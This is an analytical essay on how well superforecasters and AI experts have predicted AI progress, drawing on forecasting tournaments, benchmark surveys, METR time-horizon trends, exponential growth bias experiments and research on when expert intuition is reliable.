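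Four results are also a very small sample, and they are not independent. MATH and the Olympiad both test competition mathematics, and better language models raise scores on all four tests. A forecaster who underestimates that general improvement will forecast too low every time.

The overlap between the tests greatly affects how strongly the results favour the experts. If the tests were independent, the chance of all four results being this high would be the product of the four probabilities. That is about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. If the tests were perfectly correlated, the chance would be that of the least likely result, which is 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the experts', and the factor would be less than four. The true factor is somewhere in between, and I would not put much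 weight on the upper end.

### The other resolved questions

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

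If the superforecasters did worse on AI and equally well overall, they presumably did better somewhere else, perhaps on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

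In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed. Or perhaps people who work on a technology generally expect it to advance quickly, and AI happened to be the field that did. Four AI results and two climate results are too few to show which explanation is right. However, the superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, which counts against the idea that they are sceptical of all new technology.

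Individual superforecasters and experts also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not outperform the trend line. Whatever extra knowledge the specialists had gave them no overall advantage over extending a trend line, which requires no understanding of how neural networks work.

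Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of existential risk either. Those estimates concern catastrophe rather than AGI dates, but the result is a reason for caution about trusting someone's long-range claims because they scored well on short-range questions.

### Steinhardt's contest

An earlier contest gives some idea of what machine learning researchers expected before the XPT. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher whose group created MATH, started it in August 2021. He recruited 60 to 70 people through Hypermind, a website that pays for accurate predictions, to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasters were generalists used to forecasting for money, though not necessarily superforecasters in the formal sense.

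Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that the best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results came from language models and fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasts were much closer on the other two benchmarks, which test whether programs can recognize actions in videos and whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures. Progress on the altered pictures was slightly slower than expected.

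The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model, and Google published the result on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the contest had ended a day earlier, a forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Benchmark records can jump like this, and a trend line through the earlier MATH scores would not have predicted Minerva's score either.

Still, a generalist could have allowed for a jump. One reader of Steinhardt's post mentioned LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. The reader suggested collecting many such histories and using them as a starting point for forecasts on new benchmarks. This comparison-class method, taught in the Good Judgment Project's training course, takes some searching but very little technical knowledge.

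Steinhardt had expected less progress than the generalists, and when he first saw their forecast of more than 50% on MATH by 2025, he thought it was aggressive. He thought the median machine learning researcher would have been even further off than he was. One person had told his group that MATH was a pointless dataset because its problems were so far beyond what models could do. His impression is weak evidence, since no group of researchers had registered forecasts that he could score, but if it is right, the people with the most technical knowledge made the largest error.

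Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless. Prizes averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest, thought the limit might explain the miss on MMLU but probably not the one on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast MATH without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

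### The second year

A year later, the forecasters ranked differently. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023, published in July 2022, with the results. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, both near the middle of his range. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

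The second error illustrates what technical reading can add. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt calculated that combining the methods of Minerva and Chinchilla, two models already described in public papers, would give 74.2%. Someone who knew both papers could see that the forecast was too low even if no one did any new research.

The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt. His reasoning was mostly sound, but when he listed the likely sources of improvement on MATH, he forgot that larger models usually train on more data, which is a surprising omission for a specialist.

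Steinhardt also compared the XPT's superforecasters with its AI experts. Their forecasts were for 2024 and could not yet be scored, so he used Metaculus's 2023 forecast for 2024 in place of the actual results. By that measure, the chance that the result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile was 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU. For the AI experts, it was 15% and 30%. A well-calibrated forecast would have a chance of about 5%. The experts looked better even though their ranges were narrower, and the institute's later scoring against actual results also ranked them ahead.

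The superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress partly because they had not kept up with recent results. In the XPT's first round, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the 50% that Minerva had just reached. The Minerva paper had come out close to the deadline, and they had evidently not taken it into account. They raised their forecasts in the later round, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress. But one missed paper cannot explain the whole error, because their final forecasts still gave the eventual MATH result only a 9.3% chance.

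Access to unpublished results is another advantage that is easy to mistake for technical understanding. One participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest wrote that they skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Others with the same information may have answered it anyway, though the scores contain no evidence that anyone did.

The contest doesn't fully support Sarma and colleagues' conclusion that, over the two years, machine learning researchers improved their calibration while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The evidence that researchers did poorly in the first year comes from Steinhardt's impressions and conversations, and the experts who did well in the second year were different people. Steinhardt suspects that effort explains part of the change, because the experts were now giving formal forecasts with some money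 at stake instead of casual opinions. He also suspects that researchers who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be right than those who don't.

### Two studies of AI and biology

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Among other things, it asked them when an AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The experts knew the subject of the test but were not specialists in AI. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions, developed with 57 virologists, about practical problems in laboratory experiments. The test's writers chose questions whose answers are hard to find with a search engine.

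Most participants in both groups expected an AI to match the top team only after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. The mistake mattered for the study's main subject because the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI matched the top team.

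The study shows that deep knowledge of a test's subject gives little idea of how soon an AI will pass it. A critic of superforecasters could still fairly reply that both groups went wrong because neither understood machine learning, and the study cannot rule that out.

Forecasters erred in the opposite direction when they predicted practical help rather than test scores. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a randomized trial. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless type of virus. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had the language models of mid-2025.

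| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All participants' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The small difference between the two results could easily be due to chance, so the trial provided no sign that the models helped. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off. With so few virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant either, although the same order appeared in more than three quarters of the resampled datasets.

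The superforecasters expected less change than the specialists did in this trial, in hydrogen, in carbon capture and on the XPT's AI tests. This made them less accurate only on the AI tests. A general habit of expecting slower change would produce this pattern without any special ignorance of machine learning, but it would still be a poor habit for forecasting AI benchmarks.

### Newer surveys of AI progress

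More recent surveys show people who know a lot about AI making similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, asked about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

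The test is very small, which makes reaching a five-year forecast almost at once less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the institute's article noted that it used only 15 programming problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, about three more than the experts' median forecast for 2026. The same reader pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but different ones, so together they had already solved three.

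Superforecasters also disagreed among themselves, with the most optimistic quarter expecting at least 60% by 2030, far above the median expert's forecast. On most LEAP questions, superforecasters and experts make similar forecasts, and when they differ, the experts usually expect more progress. The two groups' forecasts were also similar in a study by METR (2025), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. Many experts and superforecasters in that study already expected models to saturate RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, by 2027.

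RE-Bench, where a score of 1 equals the human experts' baseline, was also one of five benchmarks in a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the 421 responses. About 73% of the forecasters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less.

| Benchmark | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
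|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were far better than Hypermind's first-year forecast for MATH, and not all of them were too low. But the survey had no separate group of superforecasters, so it cannot show how much of the accuracy came from knowing about AI. By 2025 any attentive forecaster had also seen several years of benchmark results beat expectations.

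News again had a large effect on the forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was roughly 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above.

Outside the benchmarks, the same AI-minded forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Knowledgeable people continued to underestimate AI progress in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

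Epoch AI compared forecasters by when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not by their knowledge of AI. Those who expected this by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's slight advantage was not statistically significant.

A person can expect rapid benchmark progress and still think AGI is decades away, as Epoch AI explains. Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away, disagree largely about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. A superforecaster who shares Erdil's view could correct every benchmark forecast in the XPT and barely change their AGI date.

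## Exponential growth bias and compounding AI trends

A forecaster who knows how fast AI has been improving can still place AGI too far in the future by extrapolating that improvement almost linearly. Psychologists have spent fifty years studying exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. This bias offers a specific explanation of how unfamiliarity with AI could lead people to forecast late dates. But it supports the charge against superforecasters only if people who know machine learning are less prone to it.

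### The first experiments

Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on exponential growth bias in 1975. They showed people figures for successive years and asked them to predict a later one by intuition. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and five years later the series reaches 22,026. About 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct value.

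*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) describes such answers with a formula. If a quantity follows y = e^(bx), where x counts the years, it grows by a factor of e^b each year. People extrapolate as if the factor were αe^(βb), where β is the share of the growth exponent they take into account and α reflects a tendency to guess high or low whatever the growth rate. Both equal 1 for a person with no bias. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1, someone who sees the numbers above would predict 148 × e^(0.2 × 5), or about 400, instead of 22,026. Someone who sees the graph would predict about 180.

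Timmers and Wagenaar wanted a presentation ordinary people could follow, so they tried shrinking series, such as the land available per person as a population grows. They gave 35 students in Utrecht half a minute for each series and told them to assume nothing would stop the trend. Among the students who predicted a value, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter were close to the correct answers. The other students estimated when a series would reach a given level. The correct answer was always 1980, five years ahead, and about three quarters of their estimates were 1982 or earlier.

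Forecasters of AGI usually estimate a date too, and researchers often express algorithmic progress as a fall in the compute a task needs. The bias may therefore be weaker in AI forecasting than the 1975 result suggests, although Timmers and Wagenaar tested dates only with shrinking series. A longer history probably wouldn't help much, since Wagenaar and Timmers found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) that people did no better when they saw more points.

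### Loans and savings

Economists took up the bias because interest compounds. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used US household surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. If someone answered $1,200, the true yearly rate would be about 35% rather than 20%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only in the first month. About 98% of respondents guessed too low. Households with larger errors borrowed more, saved less and gained more from financial advice than otherwise similar households.

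The survey question is a rough measure of the bias because it takes several calculations and the answer also depends on what people think a normal interest rate is. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, designed a more direct test. They asked 569 people from a nationally representative US panel ten questions about the value of growing or shrinking assets, and paid up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. Participants had a week and could use any tools.

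Levy and Tasoff measured each person's accuracy with a number α, which is unrelated to the α in the earlier formula. For a dollar that earns interest at a constant rate i for T periods, the person's perceived final value is

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT.

An α of 1 gives ordinary compound interest, and an α of 0 gives simple interest, which ignores compounding. Their first question was how much $100 would be worth after growing by 10% per period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673. A person with an α of 0 would say $300, and one with the median α of 0.53 would say about $375.

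A third of the participants had an α of zero, and only 4% were fully accurate. General trouble with numbers doesn't fully explain the errors, because about three quarters of participants correctly calculated a single period of growth. People with no bias had accumulated 55% to 90% more assets than fully biased people with similar incomes and education, though this doesn't prove that the bias caused the difference.

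The same bias would cause much larger errors at the growth rates common in AI. If algorithmic progress brings a threefold gain every year, the total gain after five years is 243-fold. By Levy and Tasoff's formula, a person with the median α would estimate it at about 42-fold, and someone who ignores compounding would estimate it at 11-fold.

### The pandemic experiments

In March 2020, confirmed coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies from that month with Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

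In the first study, participants guessed how many cases there had been on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average, partly because their guesses for the first three days were too high. In the second study, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people make this mistake, and their guesses followed the true curve more closely. Participants in the third study learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Those who worked through the period in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who predicted the final number directly.

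How the growth rate is expressed also makes a large difference. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, gave one group a daily growth rate and another the equivalent doubling time, with just over 110 people in each. The correct answers are based on 974 cases growing for 30 days.

| | Median answer, growth rate | Median answer, doubling time | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
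| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 5,000 | 15,000 | about 13,000 |
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 15,000 | 256,000 | about 1 million |

In the faster-growth case, 90% of people who saw the growth rate showed exponential growth bias, compared with 67% of those who saw the doubling time. The median answer was 1.5% of the correct figure in the first group and about a quarter of it in the second. AI researchers often report progress in doubling times, so forecasters who follow their work already see growth in the more helpful form.

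### Whether education or training helps

Levy and Tasoff found no relationship between exponential growth bias and education. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier work in which mathematically sophisticated people, and people with experience of growth processes, still showed the bias. However, in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends on scatterplots and found that those who knew more mathematics underestimated exponential growth less.

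Schooling may matter mostly because it helps people benefit from instruction. In the experiment behind *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants with more mathematical education did no better than others at first, but they learned more from a short training exercise. Experience may work similarly. Lammers and colleagues mention research from Israel in the early 1980s suggesting that people who had lived through very high inflation were more receptive to information that corrects the bias.

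Knowing about the bias gives little protection against it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which more than 80% of the people asked to predict case numbers expected others to underestimate them, but then underestimated the numbers themselves. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019), Cordes, Foltice and Langer found that participants also greatly overestimated their own accuracy. They point out that a calculator can do the arithmetic but doesn't help someone who has misunderstood the problem.

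Graphs reduced the bias in one study but not in another. Levy and Tasoff showed some participants a plot of the growing asset, and it made no difference, even though participants could almost read the answers to the simplest questions off the plot. Ciccione and colleagues found less bias when the vertical axis was logarithmic, so that equal distances represented equal percentage changes. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which people extend accurately. Machine learning researchers use such axes constantly, which may be the best reason to expect these researchers to show less bias.

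None of these experiments recruited superforecasters or machine learning researchers, so they can't show which group is more biased. Superforecasters may do better than the average participant because they can take weeks over a question, use a spreadsheet and check one another's reasoning. One XPT team easily compounded the trend in image classifiers to 2030. But Levy and Tasoff's participants also had time and tools, and only 6% reported using an online calculator. Those who did averaged an α of 0.84, compared with 0.52 for the rest.

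### METR's time horizons

AI forecasters now discuss the time horizon more than any other trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI system has a given chance of success. METR measures it by comparing AI systems with skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks. According to a review of its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people to attempt the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to AI systems and fitted a curve relating task length to the chance of success.

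The 50% horizon is the task length at which a model's predicted success rate falls to one half, and the 80% horizon is always much shorter. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reached 50 minutes. That 1,500-fold rise in six years is a doubling about every seven months, which became the standard figure. The next rise, to 12 hours, took only one year, a doubling about every three months, though the comparison is approximate because METR changed some of its tasks in between. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

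A forecaster therefore has to decide how much of the past to use. The choice of success rate matters too. Between Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose by a factor of almost two and a half, but the 80% horizon rose by only about 40%. The estimates are also very uncertain: METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon runs from 27 to 170 minutes, so any doubling time based on a few recent models could easily be wrong.

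### The LEAP forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Participants predicted how long the best horizon would be by the end of the year and when a system would reach 8 hours.

If a horizon starts at h hours and doubles every d months, it reaches h × 2^(t/d) hours after t months. The end of 2026 is 8.4 months after 20 April. With a starting horizon of 1.5 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours, and a four-month doubling time gives about 6.4 hours. The table compares these trends with the median forecasts.

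| | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 8 hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours | February 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The superforecasters and experts both gave almost exactly the year-end figure implied by the older trend, which doubles every seven months. A forecaster who assumed that doubling time and compounded it correctly would have given the same number, so a low forecast does not prove exponential growth bias. Years of data supported the seven-month figure, and the 80% horizon had recently grown more slowly than the 50% horizon.

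However, the bias could produce a similar number. If the horizon was doubling every four months, it would have risen by 0.75 hours in the four months before the survey. Someone who expected the same rise every four months after that would predict about 3.1 hours for the end of the year. Over such a short time, a linear projection of a fast trend gives a similar forecast to a correct exponential projection of a slow one. Even the public's forecast was only half an hour below the superforecasters'.

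The forecast date for an 8-hour horizon is more revealing, because linear and exponential growth differ more over a longer period. The superforecasters expected the horizon to rise by 2 hours by the end of 2026. If it kept rising at that constant rate, it would reach 8 hours in about July 2028, which fits their median of 2028, so their two forecasts together match linear growth. If it doubled every seven months, as their year-end forecast suggests, it would reach 8 hours in September 2027.

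That looks like exponential growth bias, but it could also be caution. The median answers to the two questions may have come from different people, and someone who sees a real chance of progress stalling will give a later median date than the trend implies. The experts' answers are harder still to reconcile with steady doubling. Even a straight line from their year-end forecast reaches 8 hours in late 2028, but they said 2030. If the forecasters failed to compound, the experts compounded less than the generalists, which is the opposite of what the charge predicts. LEAP's experts are not all AI scientists, so this doesn't show how machine learning researchers alone would have answered.

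On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Projected from the survey's opening, the seven-month trend would have reached that level in late November and the four-month trend in late August. The median forecasts of 3.4 and 3.5 hours for the end of the year will probably be too low, because they imply that the record will rise by only 10% to 13% in almost eight months.

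One model is still weak evidence for the faster trend. Records rise in jumps, and the 1.5-hour record had already been set when the survey opened, so some growth may have been overdue. Metavert found on 6 October that METR had logged no update to its time-horizons page since 8 May, so the page has no later measurement to check the trend against.

### When exponential growth slows

People can also err by expecting exponential growth to last too long. The United States had recorded 200,000 coronavirus infections by the end of March 2020. If infections had kept doubling every three days, they would have reached the whole population in early May. In AI, publicly known training runs soon fell far behind the trend in training compute that OpenAI reported in 2018.

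Schonger and Sele note that most natural growth has a limit, so a logistic curve, or S-curve, may describe it better in the long run than an exponential one. It is therefore often sensible to expect a trend to slow, and that expectation may explain some of the apparent bias in experiments. Timmers and Wagenaar ruled out a slowdown in their instructions, and Levy and Tasoff fixed the interest rates in their questions, but forecasters of AI have no guarantee that a trend will continue at the same rate.

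Early data can't easily distinguish the two kinds of curve. An S-curve with a ceiling of K hours follows

K / (1 + (K/h − 1) × 2^(−t/d)),

where h is the starting value and d the early doubling time. While the horizon is far below the ceiling, this is almost the same as h × 2^(t/d). The table starts from the Mythos result of 3.1 hours and uses a four-month doubling time, with a ceiling of 60 hours chosen only for illustration.

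| Months later | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.2 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 8 | 12.4 hours | 10.7 hours |
| 12 | 24.8 hours | 18.2 hours |
| 24 | 198 hours | 47 hours |

After a year the curves differ by about a quarter, much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model. After two years they differ by a factor of more than four. A forecaster who waited for the data to show a slowdown would learn of it late, but one who assumed a nearby ceiling could badly underestimate growth. The time horizon has no obvious ceiling, but the things that drive it may. For example, companies can't multiply their spending forever.

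Simple trend extrapolation did well in the XPT, which is a good reason to start from the trend, but forecasters still have to decide which years to include and how long the growth will last. Technical knowledge could help with both. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Companies can increase a small part of their budget much faster than the whole, so rapid progress from reinforcement learning should eventually slow. A forecaster who had seen only METR's chart would be unlikely to think of this argument. Yet a superforecaster who simply distrusts fast trends could give the same forecast for the end of 2026 as *METR Time Horizons*, which still gives a median of about three years to AGI.

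## When machine learning researchers' intuition can be trusted

Machine learning researchers understand more than superforecasters about how models work, but understanding a subject and predicting it are different skills. The charge against superforecasters depends on the assumption that people who know more about machine learning forecast it better. Experience improves some kinds of prediction much more than others, and psychologists have a fairly good idea of which kinds.

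### Regular environments and quick feedback

The standard account comes from two psychologists, Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had expected to disagree. Klein studied experts with good hunches, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. Kahneman studied professional judgements that go wrong, including his own. In the Israeli army he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew who would do well. He felt just as sure after the training school's results showed that his assessments were close to worthless.

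Kahneman and Klein's 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes skilled intuition as recognition. A person notices a cue and remembers something that provides an answer. Developing this skill requires an environment regular enough that the same cues usually precede the same outcomes, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. People can develop it even when luck affects the outcomes. A good poker player loses many hands, but good bets pay off more often than bad ones, so players can learn to recognize them.

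Confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. A mistaken hunch feels just like a skilled one, and people feel sure when the evidence fits together, even if there is little of it.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had long disagreed about experts because they had studied different fields. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. The good performers mostly judged predictable things that didn't change during the judgement, and they found out whether they had been right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expert judgement is real but develops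 only under particular conditions.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. It also encourages overconfidence, because professionals grow confident from plentiful feedback on short-term judgements and carry that confidence over to long-term judgements, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

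### Kind and wicked environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if its feedback is plentiful and accurate, and wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading. His best-known example is a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid very early. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between examinations, so he gave them the typhoid he had predicted, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

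*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which a person learns with the one in which they later make predictions. The two match in a kind environment, apart from random noise, and differ systematically in a wicked one. For example, a manager who hires only people with high test scores never finds out how the low scorers would have done. Machine learning researchers also see a skewed sample, because published papers mostly describe methods that worked.

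Any prediction about AGI goes beyond the range of past data, which is another wicked case. Environments that change over time are usually wicked too, but they can be kind if the change follows a pattern people can learn, as it does with the seasons. A steady growth rate in compute would be such a pattern, for as long as it lasted.

Feedback on AGI dates is also one-sided. A forecast that AGI would arrive by 2020 has already failed, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2090 is too late until AGI arrives. Every failed forecast so far has therefore been too early. A forecaster who learns from this record, as several XPT teams did, will learn to give later dates whether or not those dates are right.

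### Four judgements a researcher might make

Machine learning researchers get far more feedback on some kinds of prediction than on others. The table gives rough estimates for four kinds.

| Judgement | How soon the answer comes | Chances to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a training run will converge | Hours to weeks | Hundreds over a career |
| Which of two research ideas will score higher | Weeks to months | Dozens |
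| What a benchmark score will be next year | One year | A handful |
| When AGI will arrive | Unknown | None |

A training run converges if the model's error falls and settles at a low level instead of stalling or suddenly shooting up. Researchers can watch the error during a run and learn to recognize recurring warning signs. An experienced researcher's hunch about a run should therefore be good, though this is inferred from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, not from measurements of researchers' accuracy. Even here, expertise is probably fractionated, because the largest runs are so expensive that few people have watched many of them, and a sense for small runs may not carry over.

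Benchmark forecasts can be scored clearly, but only once a year, and a leading benchmark often saturates after about two years. Forecasters therefore have little time to learn how scores on any one benchmark tend to change. They can still learn something general from a very inaccurate forecast, as Steinhardt seems to have done after the first year of his contest.

Nobody has had practice at predicting when AGI will arrive. A researcher can revise a predicted date many times in response to news, but revising it doesn't show whether the earlier date was wrong.

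### Predicting which idea will work

Of researchers' judgements, the choice between two research ideas has been tested most directly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a language model into breaking its safety rules. The task was to predict, from descriptions that left out the results, which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

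Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, took part, with five assigned to each of five topics. About two thirds had published on their assigned topic, and the average researcher had written almost 19 papers. Each group judged between 6 and 12 pairs, for a total of 45, and each researcher spent about nine minutes on a pair.

The majority answer was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Random guessing would average 50%. With so few pairs, the researchers' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%, so the result rules out strong skill on pairs like these but not modest skill.

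The researchers hardly agreed with one another either. An individual's answer matched the group's majority 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% when Wen and colleagues counted only the best researcher on each topic, but they identified the best researchers by their results on the same pairs. The best of five coin-tossers on nine pairs would get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is no evidence that some researchers had real skill.

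Despite these results, research outcomes seem regular enough to learn from. When Wen and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers, it predicted 77% of 1,585 newer pairs correctly, compared with about 52% without the training. In a later study of the same kind, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small trained models did at least as well as the leading general-purpose ones. So the researchers probably lacked practice at making these predictions.

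Running experiments is a slow way to practice predicting their results. In a separate study whose results Wen and colleagues reused, testing a single idea took an expert 103 hours on average. At that rate, testing 6,000 ideas would take one person about 300 working years. Researchers can read about results much faster than they can produce them, but they rarely write down a prediction before looking.

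The comparison between the researchers and the model is less secure than the headline figures suggest. The trained model got 29 of the researchers' 45 pairs right and they got 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Its accuracy on those pairs, 64%, was also well below its 77% overall, so they were probably harder than average and the researchers might do better on typical ones. The model also got 64% on 33 pairs from unpublished experiments. Wen and colleagues tested in many ways whether it relied on superficial clues, such as the length of a description, but they couldn't rule this out completely. Their human experts were swayed by such clues, often favouring mathematically complex ideas that turned out not to work.

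Anthropic's models have also begun to make better research decisions than people, according to figures from Favaro and Clark cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from half for the 2025 models. These comparisons don't measure how often the researchers were right.

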